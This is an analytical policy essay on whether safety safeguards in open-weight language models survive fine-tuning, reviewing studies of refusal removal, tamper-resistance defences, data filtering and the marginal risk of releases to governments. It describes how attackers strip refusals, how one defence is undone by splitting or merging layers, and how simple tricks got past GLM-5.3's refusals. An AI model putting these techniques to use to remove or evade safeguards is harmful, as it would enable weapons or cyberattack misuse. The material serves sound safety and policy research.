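Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations for why fine-tuning removes refusals. New training may overwrite them, as it can overwrite anything a model learned earlier. Or being helpful may conflict with being harmless, so that training a model only to help pushes it towards helping with every request, including harmful ones.

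Other researchers had attributed the loss of refusals to a minority of unusual fine-tuning examples that conflict with refusing harmful requests. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on harmless examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with safety. Llama's compliance with harmful requests still rose above 50 percent, so unusual examples worsen the loss of refusals but aren't necessary for it.

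Their own explanation is that refusing depends on a small part of what the model computes. For each example they calculated g, a list of how much the log-probability of the right reply changes when each weight moves slightly. For a harmful request the right reply is a refusal, and for a science question it is the correct answer. They then averaged over N examples:

F = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ

The empirical Fisher information matrix, F, measures how much a small change to the weights in each direction affects the reply. The most sensitive direction in each block of weights accounted for 49 percent of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27 percent for science questions. After harmless training, sensitivity in one part of Llama's final layer rose 11-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science. If a behaviour depends on so few directions, a small update that happens to fall along one of them can disrupt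 it.

The study also tracked how the model began its replies to harmful requests. Before the harmless training, words that start a refusal became stronger than words that start an answer in the model's late layers. After it, the refusal words still gained strength, but the answering words did so earlier and ended up stronger. The model still had the information that the request was harmful, but that information no longer determined the reply.

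One experiment supports this less strongly than it appears to. The researchers copied the internal state after the last layer from the original model into the retrained one, which restored 97 percent of the original preference for refusing. A model computes its next word almost directly from that state, so the copy would have restored most of the preference wherever the damage was.

The repairs are better evidence that some safety training survives fine-tuning. Ten examples of safe behaviour brought compliance with harmful requests back to zero after the 100-example training, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Ten examples can hardly teach a model to recognise eleven kinds of harm, so it must have kept most of what it needed. Starting each reply with words such as "I'm sorry" also helped. It cut compliance from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the Llama model trained on 10,000 additional refusals,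 and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one trained on only 256. Almost any model might continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal, but the difference between these two suggests that the earlier refusal training still had some effect.

The stage at which safety training begins also seems to matter. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) built safety into pretraining instead of adding it only at the end. It reports that after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics data, compliance with harmful requests nearly quadrupled in standard models but barely changed in the models trained this way.

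### Accidental loss in a new language

Developers who adapt a model to a national language may well remove safeguards by accident, because they are thinking about grammar and local knowledge. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this case. The researchers used a language model to help write 1,000 harmless requests and replies, translated them from English into eight other languages, and used LoRA to train small versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 on each. They then sent the models 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of training.

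Before training, the smallest Gemma model complied with 30 percent of the English requests. It complied with 66 percent after training in English, 72 percent after training in Portuguese and 77 percent after training in Hindi. Training in Portuguese also raised its compliance with the Portuguese versions of the requests from 18 to 60 percent.

The results for the next larger Gemma are more worrying. Most of the non-English training made it comply with fewer harmful requests in English, but the Portuguese-trained version complied with four times as many as before in Portuguese. A ministry that ran only the standard English tests could have concluded that its new model was safer than the old one. Exam scores wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because changes in ability didn't reliably track changes in compliance.

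The smallest Qwen3 became less compliant in most languages, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so it had probably just become a worse model. Its compliance rate had started at 83 percent, so there were few refusals to remove.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports that harmless training on languages a model barely knows, or even on invented ones, can also weaken refusals.

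None of these experiments tested a national model such as T-pro 2.0 or ALLaM. Hawkins and colleagues mostly used models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the larger ones changed less. T-Tech's T-pro 2.0 is eight times the size of their largest, which might make it more stable, but T-Tech also trained it on 40 billion tokens, which leaves far more room for the weights to change. It's hard to say which effect would be stronger.

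Judging by Guo's results, a developer that checks for lost safeguards can probably restore them with little effort, but many won't check. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss this kind of failure. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a school app on a model that reliably refuses harmful requests, and doesn't realise that its own fine-tuning has removed those refusals.

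### Deliberate removal

Hossain and colleagues separate accidental from malicious changes by intent. On their scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after training meant to remove its refusals. They tried many settings and kept the most harmful result, so the 0.35 is closer to the worst accident than to a typical one. A model changed by accident usually still refuses many harmful requests.

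Deliberately removing the safeguards worked on all 21 models tested, including five that researchers had specially hardened. Each reached at least 0.74 while keeping at least nine-tenths of its exam score. In a few further runs, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion reached 0.93, so size did not protect them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a study of how terrorists might misuse AI, likewise found almost no guardrails left in open models that people had modified to stop refusing.

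Hossain and colleagues ran the same tests on base models. At worst, the base version of Qwen3-4B reached 0.89 and the finished version 0.85. Alibaba's refusal training therefore made very little difference to the model a determined modifier could end up with.

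## Can safeguards be built to survive fine-tuning, and would they stop a government?

Ordinary refusal training fails because it changes a model's replies without removing much of its knowledge. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards with more tamper resistance, which is the ability to withstand further training. Researchers usually count that training in steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. Because batches differ in size, the number of tokens is a better measure of how much computation an attack takes.

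Most proposed defences change a finished model shortly before release. They train the model against simulated attacks, slow down harmful training, or try to erase dangerous knowledge. Pretraining data filtering starts much earlier, by keeping that knowledge out of the training text.

### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known defence, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful material for several steps, as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. Training then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will be less harmful, and the cycle repeats with many kinds of attack. The aim is to find weights θ that minimise

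average over attacks of H(attack(θ)) + λ D(θ)

attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and H measures how readily it gives harmful answers. D measures how much worse the released model has become on harmless text, and λ is the weight given to D.

TAR's developers tried 26 attack set-ups in biology and 24 in chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. Most of these attacks broke the older defences, but TAR withstood a wide range of them. Its results were uneven when the attacker trained only a small part of the model, as LoRA does, or used certain learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment) that weren't used in TAR's training. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker can try a dozen learning rates in an afternoon.

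Part of the problem is that TAR simulates a new attack for every adjustment to the original weights, which takes so much computation that the developer can only simulate short attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), from a group based mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes a method called PATCHER that needs less computation. It runs one long attack, records how far each weight moved, and reuses that record for many adjustments. Each adjustment trains the model to answer safely both with and without the recorded changes added to its weights.

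The Tsinghua group fine-tuned versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful examples, then tested them on a standard set of harmful requests. The version with PATCHER complied with 18 percent of the requests, compared with 56 percent for a version with only ordinary safety training. The version with TAR complied with 91 percent, although a competing team may not have shown TAR at its best. When the group used a different collection of harmful examples, compliance rose to 71 percent with PATCHER and 76 percent with ordinary training, so most of PATCHER's advantage depended on which examples the attacker used.

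### Making harmful training slow

Another idea is to make the model's weights hard to train without changing its behaviour. Training is like walking downhill in small steps, and where the ground curves sharply, a long step overshoots. If L is the sharpest curvature, the best step size for the simplest training method is 1/L, so a larger L means training needs smaller steps and more of them.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, raise L on purpose. Their method, SpecDef, picks a few weight matrices and multiplies their strongest effects by a number such as 10,000. It then inserts an extra layer next to each matrix to cancel the multiplication, so the model gives the same answers as before, and its exam scores change by about a point at most. The procedure takes under 15 seconds on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers tried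 to retrain an 8-billion-parameter Llama treated this way, the model broke down at every learning rate they tested.

They also proved that an informed attacker can undo it. The attacker splits each treated layer into k layers, which reduces a multiplier M to its k-th root:

M → M^(1/k)

Replacing one layer with four reduces a multiplier of 10,000 to 10, and ordinary training works again. This makes the model larger, but the number of added layers grows only in proportion to k. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. SpecDef is even simpler to defeat, since an attacker who notices the extra layers can merge them into their neighbours. Rosati and colleagues recommend such methods against accidental misuse, but say they offer little security against a determined attacker.

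### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining. One common method, RMU, trains the model so that text on a dangerous subject produces random, useless internal states, while other text produces the same states as before. Circuit breaking is similar but pushes the internal states for harmful material away from their original direction.

Researchers often test the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on weapons-related biology whose questions are harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. At the highest learning rate Rosati and colleagues tried, a Llama model treated with RMU went from 26 percent to above 60 percent in about 23 fine-tuning steps. A model treated with TAR took about 66 steps to pass 60 percent, and an untreated Llama, which started at 48 percent, took 10.

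Such fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was never removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that pretraining doesn't organise knowledge in a way that allows one subject to be removed afterwards. Training meant to remove a subject mostly hides it, and a few steps of training on related text bring it back.

### What happened when outsiders tested the defences

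Casper and colleagues noticed that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench partly to close this gap. It combines nine kinds of attack, including fine-tuning on harmful examples, in other languages and on harmless data. For each pairing of attack and model, the software tries 40 combinations of settings. Testing a defence with only one combination is likely to make it look stronger.

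Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models, two versions of Llama 3 8B and one of Qwen3-8B, and also tested hardened models that other researchers had published. No defence both withstood the full set of attacks and left the model useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, one defence, TAR, lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one Llama model and made no difference on the other two models. The hardened Llama that TAR's developers had published resisted attacks somewhat better, but even before any attack it scored only 18 percent on the harder version of MMLU, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Two other defences pushed Llama's score on that exam below 10 percent, about what guessing would give.

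Some defences did help against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful examples. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could protect a company whose training data contains a few bad examples, but a security ministry that wants to remove the model's refusals has no reason to stop at 64 steps.

### Why more training wears them down

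Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these failures in *A Few Steps Further*, which sorts fifteen defences by what they are designed to deny the attacker. Some are designed to keep the model from becoming harmful. Others let it become harmful but are designed to ruin its general ability in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

All fifteen assume a limited attacker. Depending on the method, the developer prepares for small changes to the weights, for a short simulated attack, or for the internal states that harmful text produces in the model at release. The methods that wreck the model mostly rely on training it so that learning harmful answers makes it forget useful ones. Nothing maintains this protection after release, so an attacker who keeps training eventually moves the weights beyond the region the developer prepared for. Preparing for longer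 attacks doesn't fix this by itself, because the attacker can always train for longer than the developer planned.

To test this, the researchers put six of the defences on four models and attacked each combination at three learning rates. Each attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples three times, for a total of 3,375 steps. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on the same scale. The defences made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

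One combination held up at every learning rate, with a defence called VAA keeping harmfulness below 0.07 on a model called Zephyr. But before the attack, the defended Zephyr scored 42.5 percent on tests of general ability, compared with 66.4 percent for the undefended one, so much of its safety may come from being a worse model. In some other runs, the attack made the model both more harmful and less capable, which is roughly what the self-wrecking defences are designed to do. The researchers ran each attack only once and did not include TAR among the six defences they tested. Their explanation fits the results well but is less certain for the nine defences they didn't test.

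Resisting fine-tuning would not be enough. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) showed that attackers can bypass a defence without fine-tuning if it protects a model's refusals but does not remove the knowledge the model refuses to share.

### Keeping the knowledge out

That makes filtering the most promising approach. In the main experiment on it, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in how much text about dangerous biology the researchers had removed.

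The filter had two stages. The researchers used a Llama model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats, and a simple program searched the training text for those terms. Any document with at least two of them went to a second stage, where a small language model classified whether it was about the dangerous subject. More than 90 percent of documents didn't need the second stage, which used more computation. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

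For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word search flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining text. This threw away plenty of harmless biology, but the model did about as well as an unfiltered one on general exams.

The researchers compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones protected by circuit breaking, either alone or combined with training against disturbed internal states. They left out TAR because it required a lot of computation and tended to damage the model. They then attacked all the models by fine-tuning them on the threat-related documents, adjusting all the weights in two runs and using LoRA in two more. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the unfiltered ones. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the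 missing knowledge either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking.

A user can still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about the biology in the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model they tested resisted fine-tuning combined with the supplied abstracts.

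They also tried to strengthen the filter by training the models on false information about biological threats, written by a hosted model. This didn't work, and it often raised the models' scores on the threat exam. They suspect that even false biology taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

A later test casts some doubt on the 10,000-step figure. When Rosati and colleagues attacked the strictly filtered model at a slightly higher learning rate, it passed 60 percent on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps. The two results are hard to compare because O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that models could guess, having found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the full exam. Rosati and colleagues seem to have used the full exam, and their filtered model started at 41 percent, so part of its improvement may have come from learning to guess.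 Still, an attacker's choice of settings clearly matters for filtered models too.

### How much training is 300 million tokens?

By the rule used earlier, retraining a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under nine hours, costing about $17 at a rental price of $2 an hour. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates about $50 for one such run, based on the time the original attacks took and a higher rental price.

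The most durable safeguard in this research withstood an attack that cost less than a restaurant dinner for two. T-Tech used about 600 times as much computation as that attack to adapt Qwen3-32B to Russian. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attack used "not a very large amount" of training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

They expect data to be the harder part. Creating the WMDP exams and documents cost more than $200,000, and those documents are harmless stand-ins for text that would help someone make a weapon. The real text is rarer, and collecting it takes experts who can recognise it. An amateur might well fail at this stage, but a government with a biological weapons programme already employs such experts and keeps their reports.

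In other fields, the data left out of training is public. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to predict the properties of proteins, leaving out all viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, but further training on viral sequences that anyone can download restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took $47 to $79 of computing. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

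Newer methods make filtering stronger. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. These comparisons measure how little the model knows about medicine, but they are little help in estimating how much further training would restore that knowledge.

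Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured that cost directly. While pretraining on filtered text, they interrupted the process every 50 steps and trained the model to become worse at predicting the medical documents that the filter had removed. To bring their largest model, with about a billion parameters, back to an unfiltered model's level on medical papers, an attacker needed 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. In their smallest model the factor was only 3, so the method seems to improve with size. But 20 times a very small number is still small, as the comparison shows:

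| Further training | Amount | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring medicine, filtered model with 1 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens | 2 seconds |
| The same, with DETER's added suppression | 2.09 million tokens | half a minute |
| Longest attack on *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | about 300 million tokens | under 9 hours |
| Restoring viral proteins, 3 billion parameters | up to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations | 12 to 20 hours |
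| T-Tech's adaptation of Qwen3-32B | 40 billion tokens | 5,300 hours |

(The protein figure is the researchers' own estimate, and the others follow from the rule above.)

Nobody has published such a test on a model as large as the ones governments adapt, but the computing and text an attacker would need can be roughly estimated. The attack on *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.055 percent as many tokens as the model's pretraining. If a filtered version of Qwen3-32B resisted for the same share of its 36 trillion pretraining tokens, the attacker would need about 20 billion tokens and 2,700 chip-hours, roughly half of what T-Tech spent, or $5,300 at the same rental price. Computing would still be cheap, but 20 billion tokens is far more than anyone has written about making weapons. The attacker would have to repeat or reword the available text many times, and it's unclear how well that would work.

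### What a government wants from a model

The defences in these experiments mostly block access to knowledge that very few people need, or preserve refusals of plainly harmful requests. The states and networks described earlier mostly wanted help with more ordinary tasks. CopyCop rewrote news articles, and the FSB planned a chatbot for searching its own files. The Chinese police user described monitoring, profiling, translation and paperwork. A safeguard that stopped a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent would not have affected any of this work.

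Filtering seems to work when an ability depends on precise facts that appear in a small part of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering removed biological knowledge but does much less to prevent general tendencies, such as writing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests. They tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, the project that built safety into pretraining, and found that a version trained without harmful text wasn't consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the other evidence. In the protein experiments, models needed examples from a virus family to predict that family well, so removing those examples made their predictions worse.

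Language abilities are harder to isolate. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English pages, but it still learned some basic French. Rathi and Radford trace this to scattered French phrases in English documents. A developer who wanted to keep a model from translating would have to remove nearly every trace of other languages from its training data.

Weakening a model's ability in a single small language would be easier. A developer could leave most Uyghur text out of the training data, for example, to make the model less useful to police who read Uyghurs' messages. But the model would also be less useful to Uyghur speakers, and the police could restore its Uyghur through continued pretraining on the messages they hold.

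Classification is harder still to remove, because police who sort posts by whether they mention a protest need the same ability from a model as a shop that sorts complaints by product. Similarly, a model that can summarise a medical report can also summarise a file on a dissident. A developer could remove these abilities only by making the model bad at understanding text, and then hardly anyone would use it.

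Persuasion is a less certain case because none of these experiments tried to filter it out. A model trained on less propaganda might be worse at writing it. However, a model that can draft a charity's appeal or a lawyer's closing argument already has most of the skills a propagandist needs, and the propagandist can say in the prompt what to argue for.

A developer could perhaps leave these abilities in place and train the model to refuse when a government misuses them, but the model would have to recognise the misuse from the text of the request. This would be true even if no amount of fine-tuning could remove the refusal. A request to list everyone named in a set of messages looks the same whether it comes from the secret police or from a journalist investigating them. The government writes the prompt, and a downloaded model has no account history to check it against.

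Filtering a model's training data is even less useful as a safeguard when the model can search outside files. The files that the FSB wanted its chatbot to search were never in the training text, so no developer could have filtered them out.

### What durable safeguards could still do

Governments also want weapons, and a developer can reasonably filter weapons-related material out of training data even if it doesn't expect this to stop surveillance. Filtering out material on biological threats seems to reduce a model's general ability only slightly, and the effect survives ordinary adaptation. It would be most useful against states and groups that lack experts, since they would have trouble finding the missing material and checking whether a model had learned it correctly. A state with an advanced weapons programme could supply the material itself, through training or in the prompt, but such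 a state probably needs the model's help least.

Filtering out the ability to carry out cyberattacks is harder than filtering out dangerous biology, although armies show more interest in cyberattacks, as the Chinese tender for a cyber range suggests. A developer could remove texts that explain known attacks, but finding a flaw in a program also depends on understanding programs, which is one of the main reasons people use these models. *Deep Ignorance* tested only biology, so its success may not carry over to cyberattacks. Filtering would also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face's staff, who needed a model that could analyse malicious code.

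Another argument for durable safeguards, which has some merit, is that they make modification harder for weaker states. A country with few chips and machine-learning engineers may struggle with a job that would be trivial for Yandex or the PLA, and the job will get harder if DETER's results continue to improve with size. But as with other modifications, one capable team can restore the missing knowledge and share the new weights. Volunteers already remove refusals and share the resulting models, as CopyCop's choice of an "uncensored" Llama shows. They may be slower to restore dangerous biological knowledge, which fewer people want and which platforms would have better reasons to delete.

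The strongest case for durable safeguards may be that they help governments that don't want to remove them. A health ministry that adapts a model to a national language can accidentally weaken the model's refusals, and a filter would keep some protection in place even if the ministry didn't notice. A safeguard that fails after nine hours of deliberate attack is good enough for this purpose.

These methods only help if developers use them, and filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't protect the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models that governments already have. The strongest open weights now come from China, so the companies that would need to adopt filtering are mainly Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. A developer can at least test its safeguards by attacking its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

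Governments could also use filtering to censor. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that methods for removing dangerous material from training text can also remove politically unwelcome material. Only well-resourced developers could do this, because it requires training a model from scratch, but China has several such developers and Russia has at least two. A model whose training text omitted the Tiananmen Square killings would be harder to correct than one trained to avoid the subject. A user abroad could still paste an account of the killings into the prompt, but a user in Beijing might not have one or any reason to suspect that it was missing.

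## How much does an open release add to what a state could get anyway?

Since no current safeguard would stop a determined government from using a released model as it likes, the harm from a release depends largely on what that government would have used otherwise. Researchers call the difference marginal risk. For a state, the calculation is:

added value = what the state can do with the release − what it could do with its best alternative

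How much a release adds depends on more than the model's test scores. A hosted model may be more capable than a downloaded one, but its provider can read requests, refuse them and close the account. A propaganda office that rewrites news may not mind this, but a security service that wants to search informers' reports probably does. The security service's best alternative to a released model may therefore be a weaker model of its own, in which case the release adds more for it than for the propaganda office.

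The result also depends on whether we imagine the world without one release or without all of them. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI all publish strong models, so each could fairly say that its latest release added little. If none of them had published anything, Yandex would have had to build its 2025 flagship on American weights or train it from scratch.

### What a state could use instead

The most capable alternative is usually a hosted American model, even for people its provider refuses to serve. The American company Anthropic restricts access to its Claude models from China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A ministry that needs only a few dozen accounts could presumably get them too. But it would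 have to send its files to American servers, and Anthropic might find and close the accounts, as OpenAI did with the Chinese police user's ChatGPT account.

Anthropic accuses the three labs of distilling Claude into their models. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges total 16 billion tokens, two-fifths of the number T-Tech used to adapt Qwen3-32B. In September 2026 Anthropic extended the accusation to seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot that month.

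Anthropic can count exchanges on its own servers, so its figures are probably about right. But it can't see how the labs used the replies or how much the replies helped, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The evidence for specific models is weaker. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers replied that there was no evidence of this for Kimi K3, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

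Distillation directly helps only a state whose engineers already have a decent model and the chips to train it. But if a Chinese lab distils Claude and publishes the weights, anyone, including other states, can download a model with some of Claude's abilities.

Stealing the weights would give a state the closed model itself rather than the imitation it could get through distillation. A trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The hard part is getting into the developer's network or recruiting an employee, and few intelligence services could count on succeeding. The state would also need software to run the model, which closed developers don't publish. If it succeeded, it would have a better model than any open one, but it can't base its plans on a theft the way T-Bank can base its plans on the next Qwen model.

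If one country stopped releasing open weights, most states would realistically turn to another country's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, on 3 December 2026. Ergo's weights had come out two days earlier. If Moonshot had kept Kimi closed and no other Chinese model had been as good, foreign users would have lost up to three months of progress. If Amazon had kept Ergo closed, they would have lost nothing on this measure, because Kimi scored higher.

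Training from scratch is the slowest alternative, and few states have enough chips for it. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States, about 10 percent to China, and about 18 percent to all other countries combined, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. On 64 chips, T-Tech's further training of Qwen3-32B could be done in three and a half days, but Alibaba's original pretraining of the model would take more than eight years.

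### How far open models trail closed ones

For a state that can also get hosted models, an open model's added value depends partly on how far it trails the best closed models. Analysts usually express this gap as how many months earlier a closed model first reached the same score.

Raschka measures how far open models trail closed ones in general ability, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Ergo was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, so the labs' best private models may be further ahead.

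The gap seems larger in cybersecurity. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so the open model is six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

In its own tests, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026). The lower figure comes from 70 separate hacking tasks, on which the older GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. There, GLM-5.2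 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The networks had no defenders, so neither set of scores measures how well a model would do against a well-protected ministry. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a later test on three harder networks, in which the open model did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the gap was again about five months.

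| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, public models only | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 6 months (Ergo) |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, combined index | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months (GLM-5.2) |

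Public tests may understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks written after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident.

A gap in months means more when models improve quickly. Mozilla measured it by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Closed models doubled that length every 5.5 months, and open ones trailed by 4.4 months:

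ratio = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

So when the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about seven hours. This lag hardly matters to a police force that wants to translate messages, since models from a year or more ago already do that well. It matters much more for hacking. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to find and fix flaws using closed models before attackers have equally good open models.

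### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure what the release would add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert engineers and millions of dollars for computing, who could retrain a finished model but couldn't build an equally good one from scratch. A fair number of governments fit that description. The researchers played this attacker, using OpenAI's own training software.

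The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. This brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles.

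The researchers compared the retrained model with o3, which was then one of OpenAI's leading hosted models. On four internal biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It also scored below o3 in hacking, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

They also compared the retrained gpt-oss with three Chinese open models (DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3). It was generally the best of the four at biology, but on most tests at least one Chinese model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before retraining. On further tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model scored about three to five points higher than R1 with web search.

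Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers agreed that even the retrained model fell short of the company's "High" level of danger. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

The comparison may overstate or understate how much gpt-oss adds. The researchers didn't retrain the Chinese models, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger addition than it was. But in the biology tests they used a version of o3 that never refused, which outsiders couldn't get. It stood in for what attackers might extract by tricking the public version. If such tricks work badly, the real alternative is worse than this o3, and the release adds more than the comparison suggests. The researchers also didn't try to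 restore the dangerous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, which a state with a weapons programme could attempt.

Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone. Suppose five companies publish models in turn, each scoring two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous abilities. Together the releases add ten points, but each company, comparing its model only with those already available, would see an increase of two points and find no reason to withhold it.

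### What later open models have changed

In 2025 the hacking results were reassuring because every model did badly, but that is no longer true. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build a working cyberattack from start to finish by itself. Their employer, Anthropic, had announced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, in April and given it only to selected defenders. The researchers got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, using simple tricks that failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

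Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but Epoch AI's experiments support the main point. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model built attacks on six versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing for each. The attacker could copy files from a victim's computer as soon as the victim opened a web page.

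Without GLM-5.3, an attacker would have had to use an older open model or trick a closed one into helping. Neither was as good a substitute as the Chinese open models had been for gpt-oss, so GLM-5.3 probably added more to hackers' abilities than gpt-oss did. The evidence is thinner for biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models and refused none of the risky biology or hacking tasks.

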